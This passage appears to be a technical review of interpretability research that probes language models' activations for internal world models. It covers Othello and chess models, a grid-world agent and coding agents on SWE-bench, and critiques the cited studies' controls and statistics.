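*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task, which uses random labels, reflects the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe for its complexity as well as its errors.

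Othello probes also need a control for position in the sequence, since the board gains one disc per move. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shuffles labels within each position and also uses an origin control, which gives all states at the same position one random label. The score on those labels shows how much a probe could gain from position alone.

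### Removing a chess piece

Nanda and colleagues had little success with the same edits on the championship Othello model, which raised the question of whether a model needs random games to learn a usable board representation. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the dataset of human games had been too small. Karvonen trained two models on text records of 16 million human chess games. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

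Each square could now be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece from either side, giving 13 possibilities. Karvonen trained separate linear probes for White's and Black's turns, which allowed the labels to be relative. On 10,000 games that neither the model nor the probes had seen, the best probe correctly classified 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

A second probe tested for player skill, which isn't shown on the board. It classified players as below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength, and was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Nobody had trained the model to rate players, but a player's strength helps to predict the next move.

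For the editing test, Karvonen took 5,000 positions, found the piece the model was about to move, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece. On the board without the piece, 92.0% of the edited model's moves were legal, up from 40.5% for the unedited model. This comparison makes the edit look more successful than it was, because the unedited model scored badly largely by moving the missing piece. An edit that only discouraged moves by that piece would also have raised the score.

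The results on the *original* board are better evidence. The edit lowered the share of moves that were legal on that board from 99.9% to 85.4%, so 14.6% of the edited model's moves were illegal with the piece in place. Only 8.0% were illegal with the piece gone, which means at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was missing, such as moving a queen onto the square it had occupied. However, when Karvonen edited out one pawn, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct.

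### Boards that are readable but unused

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello model encodes the board linearly, but that only deeper models use that encoding to choose their moves. A probe could score about equally well on both kinds of model, so its score alone would not reveal much about whether a model uses the encoding.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, raised the same doubt about chess. They trained 24 models and had an opponent play legal moves intended to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made an illegal reply at least once. The model trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 67.3% of games against an opponent playing random moves, and in 97.2% when the opponent chose the moves after which the model gave the highest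 probability to an illegal reply.

Another opponent chose the moves after which a linear probe was most wrong about the board. The model made an illegal move in only 54.1% of games against this opponent, fewer than against random play. If the model relied on the board the probe extracts, these positions should have been difficult for it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most of the models.

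This conclusion is weaker because those probes read the last layer, by which point a model may have finished using the board. When Karvonen edited only the last layer of an 8-layer model, 42.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board, barely more than the 41.0% without any edit. Editing only the fifth layer raised this to 85.5%. A fair test must probe the layers where the board could still affect the move.

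### Is it one coherent world?

A probe checks one position at a time, so a model could pass at almost every position and still have no consistent representation of how positions relate to one another. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests of this consistency that apply to any environment with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

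The tests look several moves ahead because the legality of a single move can reveal very little. For example, players might drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

*Compression* measures whether the model treats two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same state. The researchers generated continuations after the first sequence and checked whether the model also accepted them after the second, meaning that it gave each token a probability above 1%. One mismatch in 30 samples counted as a failure.

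*Distinction* measures whether the model separates different states. When two sequences lead to different states, some continuations are legal after one but not after the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model gets right. Precision is the share of the differences the model predicts that are real differences in what is legal.

Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and also tested the two original Othello models. The last column of the table shows how often each model still produced a valid route or game when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones.

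| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid after detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Ordinary tests had not revealed these differences. Almost all the next turns the taxi models predicted were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91% of examples for the shortest-routes model and 99% for the random-walks model. The shortest-routes model found the shortest path 97% of the time. But the street map reconstructed from the random-walks model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

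Some of the low scores may underrate models that learn from skilled play. A legal continuation can fall below the 1% threshold because it is a bad move, which lowers recall. As Balogh and Jelasity note, training on good games gives a model no way to tell bad moves from illegal ones. The compression test also assumes that only the present state should affect the prediction, but in human games the earlier moves reveal how strong the players are, so a good predictor may predict different moves after two routes to the same board. Neither problem explains the detour results, in which the championship model made an illegal move in about a third of games when only 1% of its moves were replaced, and in nearly all of them at 10%.

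The random-games model passes every test, so a language model can learn a coherent board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the difference to coverage, since random play reaches all parts of the game, while skilled play and sensible taxi routes cover only a small part of what is possible. In the survey's terms, a state that a probe can decode is a world model in the weak sense. A world model in the strong sense must also be coherent, affect the output and carry over to new situations. According to the survey, the evidence for language models mostly supports the weak sense.

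The training objective may matter too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that when models learn to predict several tokens ahead, their activations become more similar for different routes that reach the same position and have the same goal. Activations for routes with different positions or goals become only slightly more similar.

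Two retests from 2025 disagree. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports on seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when a model had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard learned a mapping from one model's final-layer vectors to another's, rather than training probes. It matched the vectors with up to 99% accuracy, which they take as strong support for a shared board representation. But models trained on the same task could also agree because they all encode which moves are legal.

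Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found something close to that alternative in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They repeatedly fine-tuned a model on small datasets in which each state had a random label, then looked at how it labelled sequences it hadn't seen. A model that generalises by board should give the same label to two move sequences that reach the same board, and often give different labels to different boards. The Othello models instead tended to group positions by their legal next moves, which resembles the goal-oriented simplification seen in RePlace. This doesn't contradict the editing results, since a model can compute the board to work out the legal moves and still reuse mainly the legal moves when it learns something new.

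### A board computed from local rules

A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the model computes the board state and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule, in effect, shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has played A4, and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

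Othello has 1,036 local patterns that make a move legal. In three of the later layers, individual neurons detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average in the middle layers, so any single rule has little effect on the prediction. A follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), automates the search by fitting small decision trees to the neurons.

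Readers of the 2024 report replied that a compact algorithm would look much the same if all its checks ran at once. One pointed out that the model can't update the board move by move, because a game lasts up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. By the time the model has finished computing an earlier board, it has already computed the current one. Approximate rules that later layers refine may be close to the best such a network can do. The report doesn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules.

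The local rules are compatible with the decodable board because they appear to be how the model computes it. The model might therefore fail in unusual positions where several rules are wrong at once. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the model often determines the legal moves at an earlier layer than it completes the board. This puzzling result is also consistent with the local rules. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them. So a successful edit shows that the model uses the board, but the model may also have other ways of finding a move.

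### General language models and readouts in words

Each of these networks learned a single game. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a linear representation of space in a general model, Llama 3.2 3B. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and linear probes recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. They also reduced the activations to a few dimensions. In that smaller space, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the vector for "above and right" closely matched the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right", with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

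This is weaker evidence than the Othello results. The sentence names the relation, so a probe can succeed by detecting the word "above". The neat geometry also depends on the reduction, because in the full activations the average similarity for combined relations was only 0.40. The researchers added relation vectors to the activations to steer the output, but they counted success by whether the expected words appeared, and a vector for the word alone could produce that result. A harder test would be to describe several moves and then probe for a relation that no sentence states.

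A probe can find only the facts its labels describe, but some readouts need no labels. The simplest needs no training either. It applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Nanda and colleagues used this method to find the layer at which the legal moves appear. However, the method shows what the model is about to write, so it may not reveal whether a drawer is open when an agent is about to write "go north".

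Newer tools translate activations into ordinary sentences. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) describes this approach as increasingly workable, while a full account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though its interpretability team doesn't yet trust them as a main safeguard.

Describing world state in words could avoid the black-and-white mistake, because nobody has to choose the labels first. But if the translator is a language model, it is far more powerful than any probe discussed here, so the capacity problem returns. The sentence "the door is unlocked" might come from the activations, or from patterns the translator has learned about how such episodes usually go. Researchers can check this as they would check a probe, by comparing the descriptions with a simulator's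 labels and by editing the activations to see whether the descriptions change.

### Predicting moves and pursuing a goal

The near-perfect Othello probes are a poor guide to what a probe will find in an agent. Othello-GPT isn't an agent, and nearly the whole board matters for its task of predicting random legal moves. The RePlace models had a goal, and at the token before an action they encoded little beyond what that goal required.

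A bad move from a model that predicts moves, rather than choosing them to win, doesn't show that the model has the board wrong or failed to use it. Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the larger chess model's activations when it played against a weak setting of the Stockfish chess engine. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of such openings as played by weak players, so the unedited model may have been predicting how a weak player would continue. For an agent trying to complete a task, however, a bad move is a failure, and comparing the decoded state with the true one can help explain it.

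The game transcripts also contain every move by both sides, whereas an agent has to infer facts it hasn't observed, and its own mistakes affect what it sees next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues come closer to goal-directed behaviour in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which studies Leela Chess Zero, an engine built to win. They found that its network represents the best future moves and depends on those representations in some positions. But Leela receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to infer the state from past moves.

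## Reading an agent's map before it moves: a grid-world study

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether an agent's mistakes in crossing a grid come from a wrong picture of the grid. They decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations before each move, calculated the best moves on that map, and checked whether the agent chose one of them. Averaged over five grid sizes, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were among the best moves on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial fraction of the mistakes come from inaccurate internal maps.

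### The task

The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per cell marking it as a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. The model then chose one of four directions. If a wall was in the way, the agent stayed where it was.

The 300 test grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The agent attempted each grid ten times. A search algorithm found the shortest routes, so the researchers knew which moves were optimal at every step.

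The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. But some mistakes probably had little to do with the map. In a version with a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

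### Rebuilding the map one cell at a time

The probes read the residual stream at the last three tokens of the prompt, after the grid and before any reasoning. These chat-format tokens are a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". None of them describes the grid, so any information about it in their activations must have come through attention. Arghal and colleagues saved the vectors from an early, a middle and a late layer (7, 15 and 23). Probes on layer 15 gave the most accurate maps, and most of the results come from that layer.

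Each probe receives these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether that cell is a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. A fifth label, padding, lets the same probe handle smaller grids. Repeating the prediction for every cell with the same activations produces a complete map.

The table uses figures from the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues. It compares a linear probe to a two-layer probe with 1,024 hidden units. The last two rows show how often the cell that the two-layer probe rated most likely to contain the agent or the goal was exactly right. All values are percentages.

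| | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells correct, linear probe | 20.3 | 28.7 | 31.6 | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| Cells correct, two-layer probe | 72.4 | 69.4 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| Agent in exactly the right cell | 83 | 45 | 42 | 27 | 40 |
| Goal in exactly the right cell | 80 | 52 | 37 | 40 | 20 |

The paper's text gives the linear probe's average as 39.1%, but that is its score on the largest grids. Its average over the five grid sizes is about 29%. The text also gives the two-layer probe's best score as 75.7%, when it should be 74.7%.

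Even the two-layer probe's overall accuracy is weak evidence for a map. The scores for each type of cell imply that about half the cells in an 11×11 grid are walls. If the test grids have an outer ring of walls, like the example grid in the prompt, the ring takes up 40 of the 121 cells. Always predicting an empty walled room, without using any activations, would then get those 40 cells and about 60 open ones right. Its accuracy would be roughly 80%, higher than the two-layer probe's.

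The positions of the agent and the goal are much better evidence, because they change from grid to grid. In an 11×11 grid, the probe identified the agent's exact cell 42% of the time, compared with about 2% for picking an open cell at random.

### Why the linear probe fails

Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but a linear probe that receives a cell's coordinates as extra inputs would fail even if the encoding were linear.

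For a cell at (x, y), let the probe's margin be its score for "agent" minus its score for "open space". With h as the activations, a linear probe computes

margin = w·h + ux + vy + b

The activations add the same amount, w·h, to every cell's margin, so they can't change which cell has the highest margin. The probe would place the agent in the same cell on every grid of a given size. As with the black-and-white labels in Othello, a probe that locates the agent has to combine two inputs, here the activations and the coordinates, in a way that a single weighted sum can't.

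Another result in the paper supports this explanation. When Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the distance to the goal, which doesn't require a cell's coordinates, the linear probe did nearly as well as the two-layer one, with an average error of 3.40 steps compared with 3.16. Luo and colleagues, who also tested GPT-OSS-20B, recovered the visible part of a 5×5 map with a linear probe. A fairer test on the larger grids would train a separate linear output for each cell. The two-layer probe also raises the usual concern about how much of a strong probe's accuracy comes from its own computation rather than from information in the model's activations.

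### What the decoded map leaves out

The decoded maps are blurred. On 11×11 grids, the two-layer probe labelled the agent's true cell "agent" 85% of the time, but only 21% of the cells it gave that label were right. That is about four "agent" cells per map. For the goal, the figures were 83% and 15%, or between five and six "goal" cells per map.

Some of this blur probably comes from how the probe was trained. In the instructions published with their code, Arghal and colleagues balance the types of cell in the training data. A probe trained on as many agent cells as wall cells will label far too many cells "agent" on a real grid, where only one cell in 121 contains the agent.

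The maps also miss many walls. On 11×11 grids, the probe found 68% of them. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model doesn't represent walls in detail. But the probe reads only three tokens, and the model can still look up any wall in the prompt.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, supports this objection. It used the same model on a 9×9 grid where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. For 15 situations, the researchers asked the model directly whether the cell on each side of the agent was blocked, and it was right every time. Probes on the activations before reasoning were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The direct questions may have prompted the model to look up facts it hadn't used when choosing its move.

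### Before and after the model reasons

Arghal and colleagues also read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer. Overall accuracy had fallen from 75% to 60%. In the table, "found" is the percentage of cells of each type that the probe labelled correctly, and "correct" is the percentage of its labels of that type that were right.

| Cell type | Found, before | Found, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
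|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68 | 68 | 87 | 75 |
| Open space | 81 | 51 | 74 | 72 |
| Agent | 85 | 55 | 21 | 5 |
| Goal | 83 | 56 | 15 | 4 |

The agent and the goal became much harder to locate. By the same calculation as before, the map now contained about 11 cells labelled "agent" and 14 labelled "goal".

Okcu and colleagues found a similar decline in the key-and-door task. Their probe identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, compared with 2.6% by chance. Its best guess was at most one cell off in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after. Its accuracy in detecting whether the agent had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

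Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from a general picture of the grid towards the next action. The timing of the decision fits this account. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through. The model has usually settled on a move well before the reasoning ends, so the map is less useful at the final tokens.

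However, the model still retains information about the grid. Okcu and colleagues also asked it about its surroundings, the key and the door at points throughout its reasoning. Its answers were 82.8% accurate before its choice settled and 83.0% accurate afterwards.

### Decoding ten moves at once

The activations might also contain a planned route. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. This plan decoder is a four-layer transformer, trained on 3,000 runs and tested on 300. It has one output slot per move and predicts all ten moves at once.

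The decoder fills all ten slots at once, so no prediction can build on an earlier one. If it instead predicted one move at a time and fed each prediction back in, as a language model does, it could produce much of the route without relying on the activations. After predicting "right, right", for example, it could predict another "right" simply because routes often run straight. Filling all the slots at once makes it more likely that a coherent route comes from the activations.

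The decoder got the next move right in about 40% of runs before reasoning and in over half after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. For longer sequences, however, accuracy was lower after reasoning. The decoder got all of the first four moves right in 13% of runs before reasoning and 9% after. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but later moves slightly harder.

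Random guessing is a weak baseline for sequences, since it would predict all four moves correctly only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). If the agent often walks in straight lines, a decoder that always answered "right" four times would beat it without reading any activations. Comparison with a baseline that predicts the most common sequences would show how much the activations add.

The decoder also misses information that the model must contain. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the decoder still gets that move wrong in at least a third of runs. The decoder's low scores on later moves are therefore only weak evidence that the model does not plan further ahead.

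### Do the moves fit the decoded map?

To compare the agent's moves with its decoded map, Arghal and colleagues placed the agent and the goal in their most likely cells and calculated the optimal moves. They decoded the map from activations recorded before the agent began reasoning. The last column of the table gives the *recovery rate*, the percentage of wrong moves that would have been optimal on the decoded map.

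| Grids | Optimal on true grid | Optimal on decoded grid | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9×9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11×11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13×13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15×15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Density 0.0 (open) | 100.0 | 94.6 | no errors |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
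| Density 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| Density 1.0 (maze) | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

In every row except density 0.4, the true grid predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded grid does. The paper also reports the share of moves that are optimal on both grids. These values can't be right as described, because in most rows they are higher than the share of moves that are optimal on the decoded grid, which should include every move that is optimal on both.

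The most informative cases are those where a move is optimal on one grid but not on the other. Among moves that were wrong on the decoded grid, 86.6% were right on the true grid for the 7×7 size, and 61.1% for the 15×15 size. Combining these figures with the table gives a rough breakdown of all moves:

- On 7×7 grids, about 8.6% of moves were optimal only on the true grid (9.9% × 86.6%), and 1.3% only on the decoded one (2.7% × 48.3%).
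- On 15×15 grids, the shares were about equal, at 13.1% and 12.8%.

If the agent were following the decoded map, its moves should fit that map where it differs from the true grid. In those cases, on the smallest grids, its moves fitted the true grid more than six times as often as the decoded map.

This doesn't rule out a real connection, because the probe's errors would make the decoded map a worse guide to the agent's moves even if the agent did rely on an internal map. The recovery rate could still reveal cases where the internal map was wrong, but a wrong map can also make a wrong move look right by chance.

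### How chance can make a wrong move look right

Suppose the agent (A) is in an open room, three cells to the left of the goal (G):

```
. . . . .
. . . . .
. A . . G
. . . . .
. . . . .
```

The only optimal move is to the right, so the agent makes a mistake by moving up. Suppose the probe places both the agent and the goal one cell away from their true positions, each in a random direction that stays inside the room. There are 4 × 3 = 12 such maps, and the table gives the optimal moves on each.

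| Agent placed | Goal placed one cell up | Goal placed one cell down | Goal placed one cell left |
|---|---|---|---|
| one cell up | right | right, down | right, down |
| one cell down | right, **up** | right | right, **up** |
| one cell left | right, **up** | right, down | right |
| one cell right | right, **up** | right, down | right |

Moving up is optimal on four of the 12 maps, so random errors alone would give a 33% recovery rate for this mistake. The correct move is still optimal on all 12. Maps with purely random errors could therefore match most of the agent's good moves and also seem to explain a third of its bad ones.

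Missing walls have a similar effect. The decoded 11×11 maps omit about a third of all walls, and when an agent walks into an omitted wall on the direct route to the goal, the move looks correct on the decoded map. Okcu and colleagues examined only three moves into walls, but in all three the model correctly reported that the direction was blocked.

The pattern across densities also fits the chance explanation. The recovery rate is highest on fairly open grids, where shifting a position by one cell easily makes another direction optimal. It is lowest in mazes, where usually only one direction leads towards the goal.

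A proper control would add errors of the same kind and size as the probe's to the true grids, without using the activations, and compare the recovery rate on those maps with 57.9%. A rate of 30% would mean that the decoded maps explain many mistakes that chance doesn't, while a rate of 55% would mean that they explain almost none beyond chance. Arghal and colleagues have released their runs, activations, probes and decoded maps, so other researchers could run this comparison.

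### Allowing for uncertainty about positions

A single best guess discards much of the information in a blurred map, so the poster also reports results that allow for the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions. With more candidates, the decoded maps fit more of the agent's moves, but some of this increase is automatic if a move needs to be optimal for only one candidate. In the small room above, with the agent in its true cell and the three shifted positions as candidates for the goal, moving up, right or down would each be optimal for at least one candidate, so only moving left would count as a mistake.

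Okcu and colleagues instead weight each possible state by its decoded probability. They also fit a model to the agent's choices to estimate how much it values each state. Their *belief–action gap* is

R = max_{a′} E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where a is the move the agent made, T(s, a) is the state that move leads to, g is the estimated value of a state, and E is the average over the decoded probabilities. In a made-up example from the paper, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has the highest, 3.95. An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. If the gap is 0, no other move has a higher expected value.

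For states the probes hadn't seen in training, the average gap was 0.316 when the model had to choose a move without reasoning and 0.199 when it reasoned first. The decoded probabilities were also more spread out after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its decoded state, without making that state more precise.

Part of the fall may be automatic here too. When the probabilities are spread over many states, the expected values of different moves tend to become more similar, which shrinks the gap for any move. The researchers also fitted separate value models before and after reasoning. The earlier model predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves in new states, barely better than the 25% expected from choosing among four directions at random, and the later one predicted 45.2%. Some of the change could come from differences between these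 two imprecise models.

### Swapping the activations

None of these comparisons shows that the map affects the agent's choice, so Arghal and colleagues also used activation patching. They took pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. In each pair, the agent had chosen an optimal move on both grids. They then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's at four places: all the grid's tokens, only the cells that differed, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it.

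Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 runs, whereas copying all layers at once at the chosen tokens always did. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, as it should have.

The single-layer result is a problem for the claim that the agent acts on the decoded map. The main probe reads layer 15 just before the reasoning. Replacing the whole vector there also replaced everything the probe could decode from it, yet the agent made the same move. The model may still use the map, because it can get the positions from the grid's own tokens or from other layers. The original reasoning could also have preserved the move if it stayed in place during the edit. Okcu and colleagues found that the model's choice mostly follows the written reasoning, even when that reasoning comes from a different decision.

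The all-layers result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing every layer at all the grid's tokens with those from the other run gives later tokens the same information as if the prompt had shown the other grid. Copying every layer after the reasoning may just transfer the decision. A narrower edit that changed only the decoded position would be a better test.

### A grid with nothing hidden

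The prompt shows the whole current grid at every step, so a short program could read the exact map from the transcript, and probing the activations can't recover the state any more accurately than that. The agent also never has to remember a wall it passed earlier, infer what is behind a closed door, or notice that an old observation is out of date.

Arghal and colleagues tried a version that hid most cells until the agent came within three cells of them. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning effort didn't help, and neither did including its earlier reasoning in the transcript. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also retraced its steps and returned to known dead ends. Both models mostly reasoned about their current position and rarely about their past moves. The researchers left this version for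 future work because they couldn't tell whether the errors came from a lack of ability or a failure to pursue the goal.

Luo and colleagues used partly hidden grids, but cells the agent had already seen stayed available to it. GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal within 24 steps in 54.6% of runs and moved back and forth between the same cells at least once in 32.5%. Because their map probe covered only the cells seen so far, it didn't test whether the model infers what is still hidden.

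## Reading the state of a program while a coding agent edits it

Unlike the grid agent, which could read every wall in its prompt, a coding agent sees only the files it opens and the output of the commands it runs. Its transcript may never show whether its program is now correct. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain this information while it works on real codebases. Linear probes separated programs that pass their tests from programs that don't with an AUROC of up to 0.83. Other probes predicted the program's state at later steps, scoring above chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead. The paper concludes that coding agents represent the current program and anticipate future versions of it, but its design leaves simpler explanations open for both results.

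Earlier work probed models while they wrote a program in a single pass, or after the program was finished. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model to write programs for Karel, a robot on a grid, and partly recovered the robot's position and the way it was facing from the activations. For ordinary code, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, contrasted the activations for correct and incorrect versions of the same function. This gave a direction in activation space that identified correct versions better than the model's own confidence did. According to Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, the best accuracy of this method at picking the one correct program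 out of four ranged from 41% to 63%, and no single way of extracting the direction works best everywhere. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted correctness before the model wrote any code, reaching an AUROC of 0.88 from the last token of the prompt, and 0.84 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. A probe for correctness may therefore be detecting how hard the task looks.

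### Labelling each version of the program

The agents ran on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The tasks came from two benchmarks built on real software repositories, SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks in Python) and SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks in several languages). Each model attempted each task up to ten times, with a limit of 100 steps per run, which produced 22,714 usable runs.

Whenever a command changed the code, Silva and colleagues saved the new version and gave it four yes-or-no labels:

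- The code parses or compiles.
- It passes the benchmark's tests.
- It fails fewer tests than the original code did.
- It breaks at least one test that the original code passed.

The agent never sees the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has one set of tests that fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, and another that passes from the start and should keep passing. The agent can run the repository's existing tests or write its own, but these may pass while the hidden ones fail.

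The hidden tests are also an imperfect measure of correctness. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The tests for one task require a function name that the description never mentions. In a separate audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some programs labeled "incorrect" therefore satisfy the task description.

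A label applies until the next edit. If an agent edits the code at steps 12 and 30, the tokens it writes between them get the first edit's label. To cover the tokens before step 12, Silva and colleagues treat the original code as an edit made before the run began. This gives every token a label, but three of the four labels are negative at the start almost by definition. The original code fails the tests that the agent has to make pass, and it can't fail fewer tests than it already does or break a test that it already passes.

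Most runs contain few edits, so the labels rarely change.

| Model and benchmark | Runs | Median steps | Median edits | Runs with at most one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna, Verified | 4,991 | 55 | 2 | 40% |
| Laguna, Pro | 6,921 | 56 | 4 | 24% |
| Qwen, Verified | 4,998 | 39 | 1 | 57% |
| Qwen, Pro | 5,804 | 54 | 2 | 37% |

The probes read the residual stream at every fifth token the model generated. Generated tokens include the model's reasoning and commands but not the output it received. Silva and colleagues saved 22.4 million vectors in total from layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40 of each model. They kept all runs of a task in the same data split.

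### What the probes recovered

The table gives the AUROC at the best of the five layers.

| Model and benchmark | Parses | Passes its tests | Fails fewer tests | Breaks a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna, Verified | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Laguna, Pro | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, Verified | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, Pro | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

These scores are slightly inflated, because choosing the best layer by its test score favours layers that scored well by chance. The effect is probably small with only five layers. Di Cicco avoided it by using only the training data to choose the layer.

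The middle layers did best on the three labels that depend on tests. Qwen's probe for passing the tests on Verified scored 0.65 at layer 1, 0.81 at layer 11, 0.82 at layer 21, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40. The low score at layer 1 suggests that the current word isn't enough for the prediction. By the middle layers, the model has been able to draw repeatedly on information from earlier in the transcript.

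Silva and colleagues also applied each probe to the other benchmark without retraining. Qwen's probe for passing the tests scored 0.77 when trained on Verified and applied to Pro, and 0.78 in the other direction. Laguna's scored 0.65 and 0.67. The probes therefore detect something that is not specific to one benchmark's tasks.

The probe for parsing, by contrast, had low scores, which Silva and colleagues attribute to imbalanced labels. On Verified, more than 92% of the labels were positive, because the models rarely write Python that doesn't parse. Imbalance doesn't lower AUROC by itself, but it leaves few failures for training the probe. Up to 600,000 of Laguna's 7.5 million vectors on Verified could belong to code that doesn't parse, but they would come from a much smaller number of faulty edits, and neighbouring vectors from the same run add little new information.

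On Pro, only 52% to 57% of the labels were positive, and the parsing probes scored up to 0.78. However, they already scored 0.76 for Laguna and 0.73 for Qwen at layer 1, where the model has done very little processing. The probes are probably detecting the programming language. If code in one language usually passes the check and code in another usually fails it, a probe can predict the label from the words the agent is writing. This would also explain why the parsing probes scored no more than 0.56 when they moved between benchmarks. Scoring the probes within each language would test this.

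### What shuffled labels cannot exclude

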